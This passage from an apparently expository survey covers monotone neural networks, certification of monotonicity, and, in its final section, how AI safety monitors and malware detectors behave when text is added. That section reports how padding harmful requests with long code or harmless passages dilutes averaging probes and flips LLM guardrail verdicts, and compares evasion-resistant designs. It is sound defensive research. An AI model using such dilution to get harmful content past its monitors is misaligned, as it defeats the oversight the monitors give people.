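If a rule has a negated condition on S, adding a fact about S can make the rule stop applying. A network without negative weights can't withdraw a prediction when facts are added, so it can't learn this behaviour. For WN-hier_nmhier, which mixes hierarchy rules with rules that have negated conditions, the researchers chose false examples that would penalise a network for ignoring the negated condition. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

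They also trained intermediate versions. After each pass through the training data, they set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, until more than a chosen percentage of the output channels were stable or increasing.

| Network | Accuracy | Unbounded output channels | Planted rules without negation that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 100% | 0% |
| More than 0% stable or increasing | 79.48% | 90.91% | 0% |
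| More than 25% | 71.13% | 72.73% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.59% | 45.45% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.87% | 0% | 52% |

Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, and only about half of the rules without negation became sound. Even the first step, which made only about 9% of the output channels monotone, lowered accuracy by almost 10 points and produced no sound planted rules.

On a similar dataset, WN-cup_nmhier, accuracy fell from 83.32% to 62.74%. The network without negative weights found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were correct. Morris and colleagues conclude that it had learned the planted rules without their negated conditions.

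These two datasets show why one can't require every network to be monotone. If new information should sometimes cancel a conclusion, a network that handles it correctly must fail the second condition for some predictions. But the standard network also had only unbounded channels on the six datasets where no conclusion needed cancelling, so its negative weights there did not show that the task required them.

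On all three standard benchmarks, which had no planted rules, the restricted network was more accurate, by 1.2 points on WN18RRv1, 6.6 on FB237v1 and 31.5 on NELLv1. These gains are hard to interpret because there were few validation examples for choosing a sensible threshold. The networks could predict a link only between objects that already appeared together in some fact, and most pairs in the validation data did not.

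### Predicting links between any two objects

A *scoring function* removes this limitation. The graph network computes a list of numbers for each object, and the scoring function combines the lists of any two objects into a score for a possible link between them. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) shows when the soundness test still applies.

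The score must never fall when a number in either list rises. The scoring function RESCAL multiplies each number in the first list by each number in the second, weights the products and adds them up. Since the lists contain no negative numbers, RESCAL meets this condition if none of its weights are negative. The same approach works for several other functions, including DistMult and TuckER. It fails for TransE, which measures how close the second list is to the first plus a fixed shift. Whatever the shift, raising a number can lower the score. For example, if the shift is zero and both lists contain only the number 1, the match is perfect, but raising one of those numbers to 2 makes it worse.

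With a monotone scoring function, the tester again runs the network on one small graph for each way of merging the rule's variables. The rule P(x, y), U(x) → Q(x, y) needs two graphs, one where x and y are different objects and one where they are the same.

A scoring function can force a network to follow unwanted rules. DistMult, for example, gives a link the same score in both directions, so if a network using it has a sound rule for predicting that x is a parent of y, the same conditions must also lead it to predict that y is a parent of x.

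Rules that follow a path through a third object cause a different difficulty. Consider

Parent(x, z), Parent(z, y) → Grandparent(x, y)

The score depends on one list for x and another for y, and neither identifies the particular person in the middle. Morris and colleagues proved that with maximum aggregation, such a rule can be sound only if the network also obeys a broader rule that places separate conditions on x and y. For example, the broader rule might make everyone with a child a grandparent of everyone with a parent. A tester who saw only that the grandparent rule had passed could easily miss the broader one.

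In experiments with five random seeds, the researchers had to give true examples 50 times their usual importance when training the restricted networks, because the weights otherwise tended towards zero. On datasets with planted rules, most restricted networks lost about 5 points of accuracy. With RESCAL and maximum aggregation, accuracy fell from 92.69% to 88.59% on WN-hier, where 60% of the planted rules were sound, and from 96.1% to 94.27% on WN-sym, where 92% were sound.

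On benchmarks without planted rules, the restriction often helped. For example, it raised RESCAL's accuracy on the FB237v1 benchmark from 58.8% to 91%. However, the standard version was better at ranking true facts above false ones in the validation data, scoring 0.96 out of 1 against the restricted version's 0.61. Morris and colleagues suggest that the standard networks had overfitted those data.

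If a rule passes the soundness test, the network doesn't miss any of the rule's conclusions, but it may still predict false facts. A network that predicts every possible fact makes every rule sound. On the NELLv1 benchmark, the restricted network with a scoring function called NAM had 970 sound rules out of the 980 possible rules with one condition. It found every true fact in the test data, but only 52% of its predictions were correct, little better than accepting everything.

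### When the network takes an average

Many graph networks average the numbers of each node's neighbours, so non-negative weights are not enough to make them monotone. Suppose a network labels a company a banking group if at least half of the companies it owns are banks. A company that owns two banks and nothing else gets the label, but if it then buys three shops, the share of banks falls to 40% and it loses the label.

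In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) showed that testing one small graph is enough to determine whether some rules are sound. They considered a broad class of rules whose conclusions still hold when facts are added. For a network that averages over neighbours and has no negative weights, such a rule can be sound only if simpler sound rules cover it. The simpler rules depend on an object's own labels and which kinds of link it has, but not on anything about its neighbours.

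When a network averages over neighbours, unlabelled neighbours can dilute labelled ones. If the rule "a company that owns two banks is a banking group" is sound, the prediction must still hold after the company buys any number of unlabelled companies. As that number grows, the average approaches the value for a company that owns just one unlabelled company. The prediction must therefore hold for that company too, so the network treats every company that owns anything as a banking group.

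To test one of the simpler rules, the tester builds a graph that links an object with the required labels to a single unlabelled neighbour. That neighbour has the lowest possible numbers in every layer, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term, so adding neighbours or labels can't reduce the score below the one in the test. The property being tested therefore has a known hardest input, even though the network as a whole isn't monotone.

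The drawback is that few useful rules can be sound. On WN-sym, the network without negative weights was 100% accurate but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules across five training runs. In the 2024 experiments by Morris and colleagues, the restricted network that used sums also reached 100% accuracy on WN-sym, and all the planted rules were sound for it. Perfect accuracy on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned rules that hold on every graph.

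The test also exposed absurd rules. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, one network had learned that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to the network receiving information only along incoming links, which publications in LUBM don't have. Without information to identify publications, the network applied the label to everything.

They offer a narrower certificate for individual predictions. For each one, they write a rule that describes the object's surroundings, including exactly how many neighbours of each kind it has. Fixing these numbers prevents dilution, so the prediction proves that the rule is sound. On LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Using one of the simpler rules whenever it also explained the prediction reduced the average to 11.

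Work on other architectures has so far found gaps but offered no comparable certificate. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) tested seven models that represent concepts as points or regions in space and use their positions to score possible statements. A logically faithful model should rank statements that follow from the known facts above undecided ones, and undecided ones above contradictions. None of the seven met all the criteria, and models that ranked known facts accurately were not necessarily faithful. Using contradictions instead of random statements as the false examples in training improved faithfulness but made the ranking less accurate.

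## How can anyone know that a trained model is monotone?

Removing the negative weights from a graph network made it monotone, so tests on a few small graphs could certify a rule. Many models take a fixed list of numbers instead of a graph, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and credit score, and people often want these to be monotone too. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulators in credit scoring and insurance pricing require risk scores to move in the right direction with each risk factor, so that more debt never lowers the risk score. Developers can design a model so that it can't violate this requirement, or they can prove from the trained weights that it doesn't. Running the model can't show that it is monotone unless they try nearly every input.

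### Building monotonicity in

An ordinary network also consists of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. As with the graph networks, the whole network is monotone if the weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease. If a higher value of a feature, such as income, should lower the score, the developer feeds in the negative of that value.

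With ReLU units, requiring non-negative weights also rules out monotone functions that are not convex. ReLU(x), the larger of x and 0, is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as x grows. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one, so the network can represent only convex functions. It cannot represent min(x, 1), which is monotone but not convex because its slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1.

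Extra units don't help. A convex function's value at x = 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. But min(x, 1) is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2, so its value at 1 is ½ more than that average. Any convex approximation must therefore be off by at least ¼ at one or more of these three points.

Other activation functions remove the limit. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that a four-layer network with threshold units, which give 0 below some value and 1 above it, can approximate any monotone function. It also shows that the restriction on weights can greatly increase the number of units needed. Training follows slopes, so it can't adjust threshold units, which are flat almost everywhere. Developers have usually replaced them with smooth versions such as the sigmoid, but the sigmoid levels off at both ends, which slows training and keeps the network's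 output within a fixed range.

In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) proved that four layers of units that level off at only one end can approximate any monotone function, if the flat end alternates from layer to layer. ReLU is flat on the left, and its mirror image, min(x, 0), is flat on the right. The mirror image can be shifted to cap a value at 1, because min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0).

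More surprisingly, the same is true of four layers that use only ReLU and have no *positive* weights. For example, min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This formula multiplies by −1 both before and after the ReLU, so the output still never decreases as x increases.

In the design that Sartor and colleagues tested, weights may have either sign. If σ is the activation function, a positive weight w contributes w·σ(x) and a negative one contributes w·σ(−x). Since σ(−x) never rises with x, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that never falls. The network is therefore monotone whatever weights training produces.

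Two older designs guarantee monotonicity in other ways. A min-max network divides rising linear functions into groups, takes the smallest value in each group, and outputs the largest of those values. A lattice model stores a value at every point of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone if the stored value never falls from one grid point to the next one up. Even with only two grid points per feature, 20 features would need over a million stored values, so deep lattice networks combine many smaller lattices.

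Sartor and colleagues compared these designs on several datasets, three of which are in the table. COMPAS contains the criminal records of people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The other two concern loan defaults and heart disease.

| Design | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% |
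| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% |
| Weights of either sign | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% |

On the first two datasets, the designs differ by less than two percentage points. The plain network with non-negative weights may be less dependable than these figures suggest, because *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found that a basic version did poorly on most of its datasets. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested a newer design that learns a separate rising curve for each connection. Under a different testing procedure, it reached 69.6% on COMPAS, 65.49% on Loan Defaulter and 89.6% on Heart Disease.

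These comparisons are between monotone models, so they don't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. Krasnov and colleagues also compared their network with an unrestricted version, on artificial data where the correct answer was a monotone function of six inputs. The median squared error was 0.05 for the monotone network and 16,063 for the unrestricted one, which had overfitted. As with the graph networks, the restriction can help when the correct answer is monotone. When it isn't, a developer can subtract one monotone network from another, as Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) do in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. The result can both rise and fall, so a single worst-case test is no longer enough to certify it.

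Even a model known to be monotone may need many tests. On COMPAS, the risk score should rise with only 4 of the 13 features, such as the number of earlier convictions, so the input order doesn't compare people who differ in any of the other nine. A tester can set the four features to their maximum, but must repeat the test for every combination of the other nine. If each of those had only two possible values, the tester would need 512 tests.

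### Proving it after training

A developer can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for each sampled point where increasing a feature that should raise the output lowers it instead. This makes violations rarer but guarantees nothing between the samples. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) adds a check after training, in which a solver searches the whole input range for the most negative slope along any of these features. If the solver proves that no slope is negative, the network is monotone in those features. Otherwise, training resumes with a penalty ten times as large.

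The search is possible because a ReLU unit is either off, giving 0, or on, passing its number through unchanged. The network's slope depends only on which units are on. Consider ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which equals min(x, 1) when x is at least 0:

| Units on | Slope | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | x below 0 |
| First only | 1 | x between 0 and 1 |
| Both | 1 − 1 = 0 | x above 1 |
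| Second only | −1 | Never |

The second unit can't be on alone, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. The function is therefore monotone, although one of its weights is negative and a check of the signs alone would reject it. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained were often monotone despite having negative weights. In one, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from input to output had a negative overall weight.

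A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but a solver can rule out large groups of them at once. With 100 units in the first of two layers, the proof took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. Solving the problem exactly becomes impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables. A solver that runs out of time can still give a lower bound on the slope, and a bound of zero or more completes the proof.

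For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the layers into pairs and required each pair to be monotone, so they had to train each pair to meet that condition. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because two pairs that both reverse the order would together preserve it, like the two negative weights in 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Plotting a model's score against each feature does not prove that the model is monotone. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS with the penalty and examined its score for one person. The score never fell when they raised any one of the four features alone. But another input received a higher score even though none of these features was higher and everything else was the same.

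Monotonicity is awkward for verifiers to check because it compares two runs of a network, and they normally examine only one. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) showed how to express the comparison in a form they could check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual competition for these tools adopted a new format in 2026 that can refer to several runs directly. One of the competition's benchmarks includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and the verifiers must check that a larger input gives a larger estimate.

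Wurm shows that checking monotonicity for a ReLU network is coNP-complete, as is verifying a sorting network. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network g whose output is positive somewhere if the puzzle has a solution, and 0 everywhere if it doesn't. It then adds an input t, so that the new network outputs ReLU(g(z) − t). Where g is positive, raising t from 0 lowers the output, so checking monotonicity in t would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. The problem is believed to be even harder for networks with sigmoid units.

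The networks in published work on monotonicity over a whole input range are still small. *SMiLE* (2025), which gives a method for provably enforcing such properties, used hidden layers of 16 to 64 units in its monotonicity experiments. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the competition's networks, but the properties to be verified for it concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The competition's image transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, have only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. Even for these, the property to be verified is that the classification stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

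Some monotonicity proofs are also local, meaning they cover only inputs near a given point. One competition benchmark tests networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component, but only for shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) checked whether predicted income rose with features such as education, but only near 100 test examples. Such proofs don't justify testing only the hardest input, because the output might still decrease somewhere between these neighbourhoods and that input.

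### Testing a black box

Suppose a tester can run the model but can't see its weights. For simplicity, let each input be a list of n bits and each output be 0 or 1, where 1 means the model fails. One input is at least as hard as another if it has a 1 wherever the other does, so the hardest input is all ones.

Suppose every input tried so far has given 0. The model may always give 0, which would make it monotone, or it may give 1 on a single untried input. In the second case, the model is not monotone unless that input is all ones, because changing the input's remaining zeros to ones lowers the output from 1 to 0. To rule this out, the tester must try every input except all ones, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

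Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result is 0 until the tester finds the exception. Choosing tests at random helps little. If the exception is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,575 inputs, a tester needs about 699,000 different tests for a two-thirds chance of finding it. The worst-case test can't distinguish the two models either, because both give 0 on the all-ones input.

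Inputs that can take any value in a range are even harder to cover with tests. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) fills the gaps between tested points by using a limit on how quickly the model's slope can change. If the slope is 0.5 at some point and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, it can't turn negative within 0.05 of that point. If such neighbourhoods cover the whole range, the model is monotone.

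If the slope were 0.5 at every point tested, ten points would be enough for one feature between 0 and 1. With ten features, a regular grid would need more than 10¹⁵ points. The method also can't certify a model that is flat anywhere, because a slope of 0 gives a neighbourhood of size 0. More importantly, the tester can't learn the limit of 10 by running the model. Polo-Molina and colleagues calculate it from the network's weights, so the certificate still requires access to them.

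### Can a few tests show that a model is almost monotone?

*Property testing* is an easier problem. A yes-or-no function on n bits is *ε-far* from monotone if making it monotone requires changing its output on at least a fraction ε of all inputs. A tester must accept any monotone function and reject any ε-far function, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either verdict on any other function.

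Khot, Minzer and Safra published a method in 2015 that does this with only about √n tests for a fixed ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, whereas certainty would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 tests. Their method chooses all its tests in advance, which left open whether a method that uses earlier results to choose each test could need fewer. *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (Belovs and Blais, 2015) proved that such a method would still need at least about n^(1/4) tests, and *Beyond Talagrand Functions* (2017) raised this bound to n^(1/3).

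Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*. They proved that for any c above 0, there is a fixed ε for which every method needs at least about n^(1/2 − c) tests. Choosing tests one at a time can therefore save very little.

The lower bounds come from monotone and non-monotone functions that are hard to tell apart. In the simplest version, the functions divide many of the inputs into small regions. Within each region, the monotone functions output one secret bit, and the non-monotone ones output its opposite. To distinguish them, a tester must compare two inputs from the same region that differ in the secret bit. But changing many more than √n bits at once usually moves the input out of the region, so each comparison covers only about √n of the n candidate bits. This suggests that a tester needs about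 √n comparisons.

A tester can, however, reduce the total to about n^(1/4) tests by first finding bits it can change without leaving the region, then using them to make larger changes. Chen and colleagues blocked such shortcuts by nesting regions inside one another over several levels.

A function that passes a property test may still be unsafe. With 20 bits and ε = 1%, a function can differ from a monotone one on 10,485 inputs without being ε-far, so the tester may accept it. The model with a single exception differs on fewer than one input in a million. Repeating the test makes errors on monotone and ε-far functions less likely, but this model is neither, so the tester may still accept it. If ε were small enough for a single exception to make a function ε-far, the number of tests needed would again be close to 2ⁿ.

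The definition also gives every input equal weight, so the model may fail far more than once in a million uses if an attacker looks for the exception or users often enter it. A worst-case test requires monotonicity on every path up to the hardest input, and one exception is enough to make its conclusion false.

### Knowledge that testing can't replace

Knowing more about a function can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Belovs and Blais considered functions that add up weighted bits and compare the total with a threshold. If the tester knows that a function has this form and that no single weight dominates, about log n tests, chosen one at a time, can separate monotone functions from those far from monotone. The tests can't show that the function has this form.

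We must therefore use the system's structure, not the test, to establish the second condition for a single worst-case test, that the property carries over from harder inputs to easier ones. For a neural network, we can use its design or a proof that uses its weights. For a physical system, we may be able to use the laws that govern it.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, rely on knowledge of the second kind. They certify that systems such as road networks never reach an unsafe state by running a simulator whose internal rules they don't know. They assume that the system is monotone, which physical laws or the layout of a network can often justify. In a monotone system, raising the current state, for example by adding traffic, never lowers any part of the next state. They divide the possible states into cells, and checks at the boundaries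 of each cell cover every state inside it.

Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. The method certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. But the runs do not test monotonicity everywhere, so if the system were not monotone inside one cell, every check could succeed even though the system was unsafe.

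## Which monitors of AI systems meet the conditions?

A *monitor* scores the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers can test a monitor on a short harmful request, but in use the same request may arrive inside a million words of computer code. A successful test on the short request covers the long text only if the added code can't lower the score. Some designs guarantee this, but many do not.

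### Ordering texts by what they contain

One text lies below another if the second contains everything in the first, in the same sequence. Logs of an AI agent's actions can be ordered the same way. A monitor is monotone in this order if additions never lower its score. If such a monitor raises an alarm on a bare harmful request, it also raises one on every longer text that contains the request, so the bare request is the hardest version for it to detect.

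No single input is the hardest overall, because one harmful request need not contain another. A set of test inputs that covered every case would need a bare version of every harmful request, and nobody can list them all. A test on one request therefore certifies behaviour only on longer versions of that request.

Many monitors are monotone for some kinds of addition but not others:

| Monitor | Additions that never lower the score |
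|---|---|
| List of forbidden actions in a log | Anywhere |
| List of forbidden strings | Before or after the string |
| Highest score over short windows, each scored separately | Before or after the harmful passage |
| Highest score so far from a model that reads left to right | At the end only |
| Average score | None guaranteed |
| A language model's verdict on the whole text | None guaranteed |

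A monitor that raises an alarm when a listed action appears in the agent's log is monotone, meaning that nothing added later can cancel the alarm, because logged actions stay in the log. A monitor that looks for forbidden strings can fail this condition, because a word inserted inside a string can break it up. Joining two monotone alarms with "or" gives another monotone alarm, because new text can't cancel either of them. An exception such as "unless the text mentions a training exercise" breaks the guarantee, because adding those words can cancel the alarm.

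Suppose a monitor scores every run of up to 100 consecutive words without looking at the rest of the text, and reports the highest score. Text added before or after a harmful passage of at most 100 words creates new runs but leaves the old ones unchanged, so the highest score can't fall. This holds whatever model scores the runs, so nobody needs to prove anything about the model's weights.

Small changes to this design can remove the guarantee. If the monitor scored only runs of exactly 100 words, it would never score a 30-word request in a longer text separately from the words around it. If it cut the text into blocks (words 1 to 100, then 101 to 200, and so on), adding one word at the front would shift the contents of every block.

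A model that reads left to right bases its score at each word only on that word and the ones before it. Text added at the end can't change the earlier scores, so it can't lower the highest one, but text added in front can change them all.

### Malware detectors that ignore reassuring signs

Malware authors can often add harmless content to a program without changing what it does. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) ranks program B above program A if the changes available to an attacker can turn A into B. A detector withstands those changes if they can only raise the features it measures and its score never falls when a feature rises. If attackers can only add content, counts of suspicious items are suitable features, but proportions are not, because new content reduces the share of everything else.

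Gimenez and colleagues also argue that any detector that withstands the allowed changes can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitable features. But the proof ranks programs by the detector's own output, so it doesn't help find those features in advance.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built malware and spam detectors without negative weights, so that nothing in a file or email could count as evidence of harmlessness. They then attacked these and ordinary detectors by adding content chosen with full knowledge of the weights:

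| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Evaded, ordinary | Evaded, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, from raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, from six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Seven added words were enough to get every 2006 spam message past the ordinary filter, and four were enough for the 2007 messages.

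The 0.6% in the first row should have been zero. The raw-bytes network expects inputs of a fixed length, so the software fills the end of shorter files with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter, and the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding bytes to a file therefore lowered its score by removing some of the padding from the network's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the network ignore the padding symbol.

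The same trade-off appeared in other work from 2018. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) began with a fully monotone network, then tried softer restrictions to recover accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that a monotone detector by Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner lost about 13% of its detection rate.

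Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback by restricting only the last step of a network. Their detector for Android apps, MalSets, turns each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a list of numbers. It takes the maximum at each position across all the app's lists, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. The step that produces the lists can use weights of either sign, because it handles each feature separately.

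They tested detectors on apps from Google Play, with attacks that added up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Type of detector | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone | Evaded by strongest attack, unrestricted | Evaded, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
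| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network that sums over features | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network that takes the maximum | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

Taking the maximum did not protect the unrestricted network in the last row, because its final weights could turn a higher maximum into a lower score. Restricting only the final weights did not protect the network that sums, because added features could cancel suspicious ones in its earlier layers. The strongest attack still succeeded against it every time.

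Monotone detectors unavoidably lose some accuracy, because they can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all of its features. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when it used every feature.

### Erase-and-check

A monitor can also gain a guarantee from a procedure wrapped around an ordinary filter. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call theirs *erase-and-check*. It works on *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt, it does the following:

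1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and someone adds 15 tokens to the end. If d is 20, one of the shortened versions is P. The filter flags that version, so the procedure flags the longer prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are.

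A tester can therefore certify the procedure on a set of harmful prompts by running the filter on only the original prompts. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so erase-and-check is certain to catch at least 92% of them after any such addition. A smaller classifier, trained for the task, caught all 120 of its harmful test prompts. With d set to 20, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts when it used Llama 2 and 98% when it used the classifier.

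The filter doesn't have to be monotone, and erase-and-check isn't fully monotone either. Suppose d is 1 and the filter flags only the text P. Erase-and-check then flags P and P with one extra token, but not P with two. An alarm on the version with one extra token doesn't guarantee an alarm on the version with two, so the certificate has to start from the filter's verdict on the original prompt. If erase-and-check erased tokens back to the start, it would be monotone for text added at the end, because it would check every opening stretch of the text.

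Protecting against additions elsewhere takes more checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including anything an attacker has added, the numbers are:

| Additions covered | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | About 1.27 billion |

In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, covering six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts they tested, but it gives no certificate because the sample may leave out the original prompt.

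### Averages and verdicts on the whole text

If a monitor averages scores across a text, adding enough harmless text can lower the average until it no longer triggers an alarm. Similarly, in the graph network that took averages, buying shops lowered the proportion of banks among a company's holdings.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code and on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

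| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Highest average over 10-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |

Training the probe with learned weights on long prompts as well reduced its miss rate to 1.34%, but took 22 times as much compute. This rate measures performance on similar prompts and doesn't guarantee that other additions can't dilute the score.

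Language models that judge a whole text give no guarantee either, because nothing in their design stops added text from changing the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from harmful to safe, which violates monotonicity. The least stable model, Llama Guard 4, changed 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them from harmful to safe.

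The models were also unstable when they judged an AI system's responses instead of users' requests. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of these verdicts. In a sample of 150 changes checked by hand, 64% were from right to wrong. She et al. found that a single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and asking the models to reason for longer helped only slightly.

### How recent monitors combine scores

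*Streaming classifiers* score a response while the model is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes one that stops the model as soon as the text becomes unsafe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes another that raises an alarm once it has found k harmful tokens. Text added later can't undo an alarm from either, because the first ends the response and the second's count of harmful tokens never falls. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates several streaming classifiers by a similar rule, under which a text counts as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point.

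A monitor's current score can fall even if its alarms are permanent. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) present a probe that updates its score at every token. They want the score to rise when a user asks for something harmful and fall if the model refuses, so that the refusal can reach the user. The current score is therefore not monotone. But their evaluation flags a whole session once any part crosses the threshold, and this verdict is monotone for text added at the end.

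Other systems use a first monitor that needs little compute to select what a more compute-intensive one should examine. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a probe with a moving average to monitor every exchange. When the average crosses a threshold, a language model scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

| Monitor | How it decides | Can text added at the end cancel an alarm? |
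|---|---|---|
| Averaging probes in Kramár and colleagues | Average over the text | Yes |
| Maximum-based probes in Kramár and colleagues | Highest score or scores | No |
| Probe in Alfano and colleagues, judged by session | Any score above the threshold | No |
| *From Judgment to Interference* | k harmful tokens | No |
| *HaloGuard 2.0* | Stops when the text crosses the line | No |
| System in Cunningham and colleagues | Probe, then a weighted average with a language model's score | Not once it has blocked a response, but possibly if the language model first sees a long prompt whole |
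| Language models in She and colleagues | One verdict on the whole text | Yes |

None of the probes or streaming classifiers has a guarantee for text added at the start. A probe may score each token separately, but it uses activations that depend on all the earlier text. Alfano and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as the preceding text got longer, although differences in content may explain part of the decline.

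Two-stage systems can keep part of the guarantee. Kramár and colleagues tested one that relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and uses a language model to classify the cases in between. With a maximum-based probe, a request that scores above the upper limit remains flagged whatever text follows. This guarantee does not cover requests in the middle band, because later text may change the language model's classification.

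### The cost in false alarms

A monitor that takes the maximum score over windows of text has more chances to raise a false alarm as the text grows. Suppose each harmless window has an independent 0.1% chance of raising one. A harmless text of 1,000 windows then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the monitor flags about 63% of harmless texts of that length. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 windows.

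In practice, neighbouring windows contain similar text, so false alarms often cluster and affect a smaller share of texts than they would if windows were independent. The problem can still be severe. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the false-alarm rate of the probe with 20 maxima rose from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on long ones.

Averaging within short windows reduces false alarms by preventing one unusual token from triggering the monitor. Waiting until k tokens have been marked harmful also helps, but only for texts up to a certain length. If the classifier wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently of each other, and k is 5, the monitor flags about 0.4% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it flags about 97%, because the count never goes down.

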